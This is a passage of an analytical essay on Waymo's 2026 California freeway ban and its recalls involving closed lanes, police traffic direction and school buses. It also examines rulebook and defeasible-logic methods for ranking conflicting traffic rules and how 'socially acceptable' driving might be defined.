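The reports disagree about when the first incident, involving three cars on Route 101, took place. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to November 5. A KQED article from November 17 places it "last week", which would fit the three entries of November 9. But KQED also uses "last week" for the Interstate 280 incident, which others date to November 6, so it is probably using the phrase loosely. If so, the three cars were among the eight earlier events, and three more cars did much the same thing four days later, with an update in between.

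According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in all five areas where it had offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

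On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one on closed freeway lanes and one on intersections where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, compared with 3,871 in June, a figure NHTSA (2026) also used in its letter acknowledging the earlier recall. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a human. The November recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations, which Rivers takes to be the whole fleet. The increase of 617 therefore reflects the wider scope and any cars added since May. It doesn't show that more cars malfunctioned, because both figures count all the cars that had the software, whether or not they ever entered a closed lane.

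Waymo defends itself partly by pointing to outcomes. It says that neither the Route 101 incident nor any of the closed-lane events behind the November recall involved injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said that, by its own figures, its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

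That record deserves weight, and a regulator that ignored it could keep people in more dangerous cars. But it is an average over all the fleet's driving. Freeway work zones are a tiny part of that driving, so the cars could be much worse than humans there without noticeably changing the average. Road workers have little protection if a car comes through the cones at speed, and the lack of injuries in these entries may be partly due to where the workers happened to be standing. Potter reports that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", a description that is harder to accept after 24 entries on at least four separate days.

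### An officer hidden from view

The statement about no collisions does not cover the second recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Waymo that correctly followed an officer's directions at first, before the officer was temporarily hidden from view and a collision followed.

According to NHTSA's notice, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), the recalled cars stop when an officer gestures but may not stay stopped, so they could enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers software older than a September 17 update. Waymo finished installing the remedy on November 6, before filing the recall.

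The formula for D_t in the working definition covers this case because it keeps the duty in force while the officer is out of sight. If a bus passed in front of the officer, a car that didn't remember the officer would detect a green light and an intersection with nobody directing traffic. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether Waymo's software lacked this memory or failed for some other reason.

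A car that remembers an officer's order to stop also has to recognize when the order no longer applies. Suppose an officer stops the car while a technician repairs the traffic lights. The lights come back on, and the officer drives away without waving anyone through. Human drivers understand that the lights apply again, but a car that waits for the officer's signal would sit at the green light indefinitely.

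The rule therefore needs a second release condition for when the officer has left, and the car has to distinguish that from the officer being hidden. An engineer might use a timer. A 40-foot bus at 10 mph takes a little under three seconds to pass a given point, so five seconds would be enough. But if the bus stops in a queue, it might hide the officer for a minute, and the timer would release the car into cross traffic. A longer timer keeps the car waiting at more green lights. Tracking the officer's movement helps more than any timer, since an officer who was walking towards the kerb when the bus arrived has probably left, and one who was standing in the middle of the junction is probably still there.

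Deciding whose directions to follow is also difficult. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A reflective vest costs very little, and after a crash a passer-by may start directing traffic before any official arrives. That person usually has no legal authority, yet most drivers sensibly follow the directions. Pranksters can easily control a car that obeys anyone in a vest, but a car that insists on a badge will block the road while everyone else gets past the wreck. Hogan also asks what happens when an officer's detour leads onto a freeway where the car may not drive. This has become a practical question since the ban, and the answer depends on which rule takes priority.

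The incident on Interstate 280 shows that a direction can be largely implicit. In a traffic break, one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them while workers clear debris or a wreck further on. The patrol car's movement over several seconds conveys the instruction, without a sign or a gesture towards any particular driver. A single image might show only a police car straddling a lane line.

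Hogan remembers finding the manoeuvre confusing the first time, but slowing down anyway because an officer swerving with lights on presumably did not want to be passed. The Waymo tried to get past, and judged by geometry alone, the road was open. Rivers says the car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and footage that Potter describes shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

An engineer who has heard of traffic breaks can easily write a rule for them: don't pass a police car that has its lights on and is weaving across lanes. Hogan expects the industry to progress this way, "recall by recall". That may work for traffic breaks, because the manoeuvre is fairly uniform. The record on construction zones is less encouraging, because Waymo already knew the rule but its cars kept failing to recognise where it applied.

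### Publishing closures as data

One reply is that the car shouldn't have to infer the closure from cones. Highway agencies plan most long closures in advance and could publish them in a machine-readable format, which would supply the value missing from the formula.

The Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for sharing work zone data that the US Department of Transportation developed with state agencies and companies. Each closure's record gives the road and direction, the start and end positions, the start and end times, and the effect on traffic. The record can also list each lane as open or closed, give a reduced speed limit, and indicate whether workers are present. Positions and times can be marked as verified or estimated. Equipment such as arrow boards can report its own location through a separate feed.

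Closure feeds are best suited to pre-planned zones like those in Phoenix. If the closure was in a feed, a car could have ruled out the ramp before leaving the depot, even if it never recognised the sign. Waymo's June remedy added operational changes to identify planned closures. It is unclear from the accounts of the October and November events how many of those closures were planned or whether any feed listed them.

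The first weakness of these feeds is incomplete coverage. Agencies publish them voluntarily, and those that do are mostly state transport departments and other large road operators. A state may list a month-long freeway project but not the city crew that closes a lane for an hour to mend a water main, or the tow-truck driver who puts out three cones. A vehicle therefore can't assume that a road is open because the feed is empty, just as it can't assume that a school bus has its signals off because no transponder message arrives.

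Changes during the work are a harder problem. Suppose the feed correctly lists the right lane as closed from 9 p.m., starting at a bridge. At 1 a.m. a lorry spills gravel just before the bridge, so the crew moves the taper 500 feet upstream. The feed lists those 500 feet as open until somebody updates it, and a car at 65 mph covers them in a little over five seconds. Cones with location transmitters could correct the record automatically. However, an ordinary satellite position can be wrong by ten feet or more, nearly the width of a lane, so it could show that the closure had moved along the road but not reliably which lane each cone was in.

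A closure missing from the feed is more dangerous than an outdated listing. If the feed lists a closure that has already ended, the car avoids a usable lane and loses a few seconds, but if it omits a current closure, the car may drive toward workers. A sensible program therefore treats a listed closure as a reason to stay out or slow down, but never treats the lack of one as permission to enter. Used this way, the feed prevents some of the failures, though the car still needs its cameras.

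California has gone further for emergencies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Automated vehicles must stay out of the zone while the incident lasts, and any already inside must leave. The software can check compliance by comparing the vehicle's position with a boundary on a map, without interpreting an officer's gestures.

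It suits a large fire or a shooting, where the area stays fixed for an hour and someone has time to draw it. It would help little in a traffic break, where the closed stretch of road moves with the patrol car, or at an intersection where an officer changes the instruction every thirty seconds.

### How well models read cones and hands

Since the feeds can't cover everything, cars will still have to interpret work zones themselves. In 2024, Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced ROADWork, a set of work-zone images and videos, to test how well existing models do this. General-purpose models did badly. Training object detectors on the new images raised their average precision by 32.2 points, on a 0-to-100 scale where correct detections raise the score and false ones lower it. Vision-language models also struggled to describe the scenes until the team gave them similar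 training.

An improvement that large suggests that much of the early failure came from a lack of examples, which a company with a large fleet and many cameras can collect. But even a car that detected every cone on Route 101 would still have to group a dozen cones into one line, decide which side of the line is closed, and allow for a cone that has fallen over.

Vision-language models have performed poorly on police gestures. In 2025, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested them, without special training, on acted and real clips of traffic gestures such as "stop" and "reverse". The models' classification scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 on the F1 scale, where 1 would mean no missed gestures and no false ones. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions with ones written by human experts, the score rose only to 0.70. The gestures were evidently hard to classify even with a good description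 of what the person was doing.

Those models are now well over a year old, and current ones probably do better. Waymo's system, which uses a vision-language model for hints about officers' hand signals, also has training data and sensors that the test did not include. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what its cars can do today. But the tested models did struggle with gestures, even though they could already describe an ordinary street scene fluently.

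Even with a far better score, a fleet would make regular errors. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met one person directing traffic per week and read the directions correctly 99% of the time, the fleet would still make about 45 mistakes a week. Most of them would probably only delay traffic, because an officer whose signal fails the first time usually shouts and repeats it with larger movements.

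## When rules conflict

The cars in Waymo's school-bus recall, number 25E084, detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, as the law required, but then drove on because of another rule in the same software. An engineer who checked either rule alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Why the waiting cars drove off

The other rule was to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. Human drivers follow a similar rule. A driver blocking the end of a narrow street ought to move when a bus is trying to turn out of it.

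The software already had this feature before the August 2025 update. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Based on the new predictions, the software classified some waiting cars as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
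| September 22 | First known event, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in passes of stopped school buses identify the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 vehicles |
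| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses, decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

The remedy changed which rule takes priority, so the software no longer put moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The update also included other improvements related to school buses, but the filing doesn't describe them or indicate whether Waymo corrected the predictions.

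In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, the school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Both this figure and the 12 may be right, since Waymo counted only citations that it had linked to this one behaviour. In one case, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

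### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019), from the self-driving company nuTonomy, presents a method for handling such conflicts. It treats each rule as a score for a whole outcome, meaning the movements of the car and of everyone around it. The score is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. A speed-limit rule, for example, might count the seconds the car spends above the limit.

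They grade violations this way because a car sometimes has to break a rule, and should then break it as little as possible. They also don't rule out any outcome as infeasible, because even if every option is catastrophic, the car has to take the least bad one.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, a higher-ranked rule exists on which x scores better:

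x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

The school-bus conflict needs only two rules. Let STAY be the number of seconds the car spends driving past a bus with its signals on, and CLEAR the number of seconds for which the software expects the car to hold up the bus. With some invented scores, the car's two options look like this:

| Rule | Wait | Drive on |
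|---|---|---|
| STAY | 0 | 4 |
| CLEAR | 20 | 2 |

If STAY ranks higher, the car waits because waiting does better on STAY, even though it does worse on CLEAR. If CLEAR ranks higher, the car drives on because 2 is less than 20, and the four seconds of illegal driving don't affect the choice.

Suppose the software correctly predicts that a bus loading children isn't trying to go anywhere. CLEAR is then zero for both options, so STAY determines the choice, and the car waits regardless of which rule ranks higher. A bad ranking can stay in the software harmlessly for months, until a prediction goes wrong. That would fit Waymo's account of an old feature that caused trouble only after something else was changed.

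The remedy of putting STAY on top stops a wrong forecast about the bus from making the car leave. But if the car believes that the bus's signals are off, as it did after the remote agent's wrong answer in January 2026, STAY is zero for both options and even a slight reason to move will decide the choice.

If the rules are weighted instead of ranked, a long enough wait will make the car drive on whatever the weights are, which can't happen with a ranking. If each second of violating STAY adds a penalty of w and each second of violating CLEAR adds 1, waiting has a penalty of 20 and driving on has a penalty of 4w + 2, so the car waits only if w is more than 4.5. A weight of 10 would be enough here, but if the children take a minute to board, the penalty for waiting rises to 60, and the car drives on unless w is more than 14.5. Boarding can take much longer than that for a child in a wheelchair,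 and the NTSB notes that one of the Austin incidents, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

A strict ranking has a drawback when the car is uncertain. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the yellow vehicle ahead is a repair truck. Driving past then has an expected STAY score of 0.001 × 4, or 0.004. Because this is more than zero, the car waits behind the vehicle as long as any doubt remains. An engineer can set a threshold below which a risk counts as zero, but then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the ranking seemed to avoid. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) attempts to extend the method to uncertain outcomes.

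### Leaving some rules unranked

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane, such as a double-parked van. The car can stop behind the van, squeeze past within its lane, cross the line to leave a comfortable gap, or cross it and take a wider detour.

In the rulebook, getting past the obstacle ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping a minimum distance from obstacles rank between them, and neither outranks the other. This ranking rules out stopping, which leaves the car stuck, and the wide detour, which is longer than the other route across the line and no better in any other respect. It doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past the obstacle or cross the line. The car squeezes past if engineers rank staying in the lane above keeping the minimum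 distance, and crosses if they do the opposite.

So whether a driver may cross a solid line to get round a van depends on one missing priority between rules, which logic can't supply. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set such priorities after public discussion and developers resolve whatever is left. Some choices would be hard for any regulator, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two rules that may have no order of priority.

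Unranked pairs also make a rulebook easier to extend. A company can write a base version for all countries and add local priorities later. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between unranked rules never reverses a preference the base version had settled, and neither does adding a new rule at the very bottom. A rule added anywhere else may change how the car behaves in situations that engineers have already tested.

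This guarantee is useful, but it would not have caught the problem with the August release. Waymo attributed that problem to new predictions, so in rulebook terms, one of the scores could have been wrong even if the rules and their order had not changed.

### Exceptions that defeat a rule

Lawyers usually resolve conflicts without scoring anything. They state a general rule, then an exception that defeats it. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal version of this practice, in which "deontic" refers to duties and permissions. Guido Governatori, who helped to develop it, applied it to traffic law with Hanif Bhuiyan and others in *Traffic Rules Encoding Using Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2020). The school-bus conflict might look like this:

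r₁: a school bus is showing its signal ⇒ duty to stay stopped

r₂: the car is blocking a priority vehicle ⇒ duty to move

r₃: the bus driver waves the car on ⇒ permission to move

r₁ defeats r₂, and r₃ defeats r₁

To decide whether the car has a duty to stay stopped, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion whose condition is true. It then checks every rule with a conflicting conclusion. The duty holds only if each of these rules has a false condition or a stronger rule overrides it. If the car believes that it is blocking the bus, r₁ and r₂ both apply, but r₁ overrides r₂ and the car stays. If the bus driver waves, r₃ removes the duty.

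If the programmer forgets to write that r₁ defeats r₂, the program derives neither duty. A legal analyst would welcome this result because it exposes a gap in the rules. But the car still has to do something, so engineers need to find such gaps before it goes on the road. They can have a computer list every pair of rules with opposite conclusions and no ranking between them.

The logic can also express what the car should do after it breaks a rule. A chain such as "stay out of the closed lane; failing that, slow to walking pace" gives the car a second duty if it violates the first.

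Henry Prakken's *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), a case study of Dutch law, lists exceptions and rule conflicts among the features of traffic law that are hard for computers to handle. Defeasible logic handles both quite naturally, and its reasoning can be written as a short chain that a judge could read. Its weakness for driving is that it treats a duty as either met or broken. Under the rules above, a car that rolls six inches forward violates r₁ as much as one that drives past the bus at 35 mph. A rulebook distinguishes the two by scoring each violation.

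### From a ranking to a steering angle

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao et al., 2021) connects a rulebook to a car's controller, which neither of the previous methods does. The procedure first looks for controls that satisfy every rule. If none exist, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rules and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a solution. In the school-bus example, no path satisfies both STAY and CLEAR, so the procedure relaxes CLEAR and the car waits.

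The same procedure can be used to judge driving afterwards, and it is fairer than counting broken rules. A trajectory fails if the computer can find another one whose violations rank as less serious. Driving past the bus fails because the car could have waited, but crossing a line to avoid a crash passes if every alternative was worse.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a stricter structure in which any two rules can be compared by priority. It also scores violations at three levels. For example, a car that passes several cyclists too closely gets a score for each moment, for each cyclist and for the whole drive.

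Working through ranked rules one level at a time can be slow, because the computer may have to solve a new problem at each level. A car that replans ten times a second has a tenth of a second to solve them all. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes W-SQP, a controller from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that gives up the strict ranking to save time. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, with safety at the top, then traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It then solves a single problem in which violations in a higher tier carry much larger penalties. A typical solution took 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104.

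The team tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic and compared it with a replay of the human driver's actions. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the human's. But compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.9 points lower for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces, mostly in scenes where the controller's path differed greatly from the human's.

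Like any weighted sum, W-SQP lets a large enough gain in a low tier outweigh a violation in a high one, as its designers acknowledge. Small violations are especially easy to outweigh because the penalty grows with the square of the violation. Suppose the weight is 100 for traffic regulations and 1 for efficiency. A regulatory violation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 100 × 0.1², or 1, and an efficiency violation of 2 adds 4, so the controller will break the regulation slightly to avoid the delay. W-SQP treats even collision avoidance as a penalty, and only the limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

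The nine families don't include school buses, emergency vehicles or people directing traffic, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts over meaning. The controller also plans only three seconds ahead, while a bus may load for a minute. Its most useful feature here may be its log, which shows engineers how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle. NHTSA (2025) wanted much the same information in December 2025, when it asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each potential school-bus violation.

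### An ambulance behind a car at a red light

Suppose a car is first in the queue at a red light when an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind it. A traffic island on one side and a kerb on the other leave no room to pull over. If the car rolls ten feet past the stop line and turns a little to the right, the ambulance can get through.

Texas law does little to resolve the conflict between stopping at a red light and making way for an emergency vehicle. Section 545.156 of the Transportation Code requires drivers to yield to an approaching emergency vehicle, pull as close as possible to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. The section doesn't permit drivers to cross a red light, and a car that creeps past the line is moving towards the intersection it is required to keep clear of.

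The scores below are invented.

| Rule | Stay put | Roll forward ten feet | Drive through the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision (1 = likely) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Make way (seconds of delay to the ambulance) | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Obey the red light (feet past the line) | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Ranking collision avoidance first rules out driving through the junction. If making way for the ambulance ranks above obeying the red light, the car rolls forward. Otherwise, it stays put and the ambulance waits 30 seconds for the green.

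Countries differ on whether a driver may cross the stop line at a red light to let an emergency vehicle pass. Under Rule 219 of the UK Highway Code, drivers should make way "while complying with all traffic signs", which in British law include traffic lights. German regulations require other road users to clear the way at once, and in practice it is generally accepted that a driver may edge carefully over the line to do so. A base rulebook can leave the red-light and emergency-vehicle rules unranked, so that Britain and Germany can each add the priority they want.

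One fixed order of broad rules can't handle both the ambulance and the school bus, even within the same country. Suppose the software has one rule to obey stop signals, which covers traffic lights and school buses, and another to make way for priority vehicles, which covers ambulances and buses. The stop rule must rank higher for the car to respond correctly to the school bus, but a German ambulance crew would want it to rank lower. Whichever order the engineers choose, the car does the wrong thing in one of the two cases.

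Narrower rules solve the problem. This order works in both scenes:

school-bus signals > making way for ambulances > red lights > not holding up buses

But the ranking may give the wrong answer in a third scene, where the ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a loading school bus. The ranking makes the car wait, which is right while a child is in the road but more doubtful once the children are all in their seats and the bus driver, who hasn't heard the siren, is still fastening a seat belt. Engineers could split the school-bus rule in two, but every split gives them more rules to rank, and new scenes will keep turning up. This is the problem of unlisted exceptions again, although a ranking makes it smaller because it settles every conflict among its rules, including those nobody thought of, while a list of exceptions settles only the conflicts on the list.

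Many apparent conflicts also go away if the car looks for another option. On a wide enough street, the driver behind the school bus can satisfy both duties by pulling to the right without passing the bus. Xiao's procedure would find this solution because it tries to satisfy every rule before it relaxes any.

Some researchers have concluded that the priority order of rules should change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes for automated driving, allows different rulebooks for different scenarios. In one example, the automated vehicle is an ambulance on an emergency call. Making progress may then rank above the rules of the road, so the vehicle may briefly drive against traffic. Users reorder whole groups of rules instead of single rules. A program can also learn the order by swapping groups, one pair at a time, to match people's stated preferences between trajectories.

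Changing the order of the rules by situation adds a source of error, because the software must first recognise the situation instead of relying on a priority fixed at design time. If a car mistakes a school bus for an ambulance, it could apply the wrong rules to everything that follows. It seems safer to keep one order with narrow rules where that works, and to change the order only for conditions that the car can detect reliably, such as which country it is in.

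Testing every combination of rules is a large job, since the 307 rules of the UK Highway Code make 46,971 pairs. Most of these pairs never apply at the same time. Advice about motorways, for example, rarely conflicts with advice about level crossings. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about combined traffic rules, uses a language model to discard pairs that cannot occur at the same place and time, then builds questions and pictures from the remaining pairs. The filter would keep a pair like the one in the example of the ambulance at the red light, where an engineer who tested each rule separately would never see the conflict.

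### Most incidents came after the fix

NHTSA's recall query into this remedy, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Thomas reports in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) that the agency opened the query on November 6, 2026, and announced it three days later. Most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will now look for their causes and could demand a new or wider recall.

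This doesn't yet show that the fix failed, though it looks bad for Waymo, partly because the fleet drove far more miles after the fix than before it. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. Nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query, including perhaps 35 weeks of school. As the fleet grew, its weekly mileage rose from about two million in October 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), to over four million by February 2026. That makes roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the fix and 140 million during school weeks after it. If the fix prevented 80% of violations per mile, about 61% of all the violations would still have happened after it.

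The estimate is rough, and its assumption that the period before the fix lasted nine weeks favours Waymo. In its first set of questions, NHTSA asked for incidents going back three years. If its count includes incidents from before September 2025, the earlier period was much longer than nine weeks, and it is more worrying that most of the incidents happened after the fix. Miles are also a poor substitute for encounters with school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the right figure to divide by, but the answer isn't public. The number of incidents isn't public either. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marked the total as confidential in its summary.

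NHTSA's investigation covered any car that passed a school bus while the bus was loading or unloading, was about to start or had just finished doing so, or had its stop arm out. The recall covered only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then set off too early. The Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation looks different, because the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus and turned left around it. Giving one rule priority over another wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

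The January incident on East Oltorf Street is harder to classify. The car stopped and then set off too early, which almost exactly matches the defect described in Waymo's filing. But the known trigger was the remote agent's wrong answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. Whether this counts as a failure of the fix depends on whether the defect is defined by the car's behaviour or by its cause. A parent at the bus stop would care only about the behaviour, but an engineer needs to know the cause because different causes need different repairs.

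Waymo's software fix began rolling out on November 5 and took until November 17, so some early reports that it wasn't working may involve cars that still had the old software. Austin ISD, for example, complained that five violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter assuring it that the updates were in place. By early December, Waymo believed its cars handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

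Waymo's strongest reply is still the lack of citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period covers the end of one school year and about eleven weeks of the next, with the fleet driving more than ever. But citations can fall well short of violations. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, although the district had documented 19 violations. Waymo's statement also doesn't explain the months from November to March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company says it will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

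The cars' records could settle most of this. If a car drove off after November 17 because it classified itself as blocking a bus, the new priority didn't work. If it drove off because it or a remote agent treated the signals as off, the priority may work perfectly but have never come into play.

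## What socially acceptable driving means

A car can drive the way people drive and still do something the same people would condemn. Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall in December 2025, it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. That comparison seems fair, and it fits Cheng and colleagues' definition of semantic safety constraints, which depends on what is "socially acceptable", but it doesn't show whether people find passing a school bus acceptable.

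### Four standards and three scenes

"Socially acceptable" has at least four possible meanings. One is whatever the law allows, including its exceptions. Another is what most drivers do. A third, which several governments refer to, is how an imagined careful and competent driver would drive. The fourth is what the people affected would accept if they knew the facts. Those people include passengers, pedestrians and parents as well as other drivers.

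The way people drive can easily differ from the driving they find acceptable. A man who drives past a school at 40 mph every morning may be furious when somebody does the same outside his own house.

Three examples help explain what socially acceptable driving means. In the first, six vehicles, most with human drivers, passed the stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in January 2026. In the second, a car joins a freeway where the limit is 65 mph and traffic is moving at 72. In the third, a delivery van has double-parked beside a solid centre line while the oncoming lane is empty.

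| Standard | School bus | Merging | Double-parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law | Stop and wait | Stay at or below 65 mph | Depends on the place |
| Common practice | Stop in most places, but pass on that street that morning | Match the traffic | Go round |
| Careful and competent driver | Stop and wait | Disputed | Go round slowly once the way is clear |
| People affected | Stop and wait | Divided | Divided |

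The usual argument for merging at 72 mph, that a slower car endangers everybody behind it, is weak at these speeds. A lorry 150 feet behind a car merging at the limit gains on it by about 10 feet per second, so the lorry driver has almost 15 seconds to ease off. If the traffic is moving at 80 mph, the driver has under seven seconds, and the case for speeding up is stronger. Proposed guidance on the UN's new rules for automated cars, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), treats joining from an on-ramp as normal interaction even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. A car that merges at the limit is therefore not disrupting traffic unreasonably.

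Laws on passing a stopped delivery van vary. Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so there is no conflict in Britain. Where the law has no such exception, a driver must either break it or wait for the delivery to finish.

### How often people pass school buses

The main US figures on illegal passing of school buses come from a one-day count that NASDPTS, the association of state officials who oversee school transport, has run in most years since 2011. Bus drivers use a standard form from NASDPTS's *National Stop Arm Violation Count* to record every vehicle that passes them illegally.

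School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) gives the latest results. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia counted 56,024 illegal passes, or 0.55 per bus, the lowest rate in the survey's history. Those drivers were about 26% of the national total. NASDPTS scaled the count up to all bus drivers and a 180-day school year, and estimated more than 38.4 million violations.

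The method is rough because the bus drivers count while they are busy with the children, and each state picks its own day. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease Still Too Many* describes a talk by the psychologist Michael Hout, who wants the drivers who stop legally to be counted too. Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT, found that stop-arm violations are significantly underreported.

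Nobody can tell from the survey what share of drivers break the rule, because it doesn't include a count of legal stops. If a bus makes 20 stops a day and three cars meet it at each one, 0.55 passes in 60 encounters means that about 1% of drivers go past. If only one car meets it at each stop, the share is nearly 3%. Most drivers stop in both cases, so national practice agrees with the law, but practice on East Oltorf Street that morning did not. Anyone who uses common practice as the standard has to choose the street and the hour, and that choice may change the answer.

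There are better reasons to reject defining acceptable driving by common practice. Practice shifts with enforcement. Austin puts cameras on its buses, and according to Koopman only about 2% of the drivers caught offend again. Under this definition, installing a camera on a bus would change whether driving past it was wrong. The standard would also become circular as fleets grow, because automated cars would make up a growing share of the traffic that set it.

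Common practice still matters as evidence of what other people expect. A car that brakes where nobody else brakes may get hit from behind, even if it is in the right. Companies feel pressure to match how people drive. Futurism's *Straight Bussin* reports that Waymo had begun reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively around the time of its dispute with the Austin schools.

### The careful and competent driver becomes law

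The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer overall. A vehicle must also be able to drive legally, which the Act defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The government published a draft statement in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles include following traffic laws and the Highway Code, behaving predictably, and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. The government rejected the average driver as a benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It also decided against a standard higher than careful and competent driving, partly because nobody has defined one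 and partly because it expected a higher standard to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

Under one of the principles, if a company compares its car with human drivers or uses their data, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This deliberately excludes much of how people commonly drive. Britain has not finished writing the standard. The consultation closed on September 9, and the final statement goes to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

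Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the UN's two new texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they also require compliance with traffic laws, however well the vehicle drives. The manufacturer must prove its claim in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step.

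Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The other text, the technical regulation, doesn't bind American companies by itself. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country must put it into its own law, and the United States almost certainly won't.

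Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving deals with the double-parked van more directly. The car must be able to follow traffic rules by itself. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any that would endanger people.

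This keeps a person responsible for each deliberate violation but adds a delay. The staffing looks manageable. If each of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recall, met two such vans a day and each request took a minute, the fleet would need about 150 hours of supervision a day, or about six people on duty at all times. Requests don't arrive evenly, though, as the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco showed.

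### What "competent" leaves open

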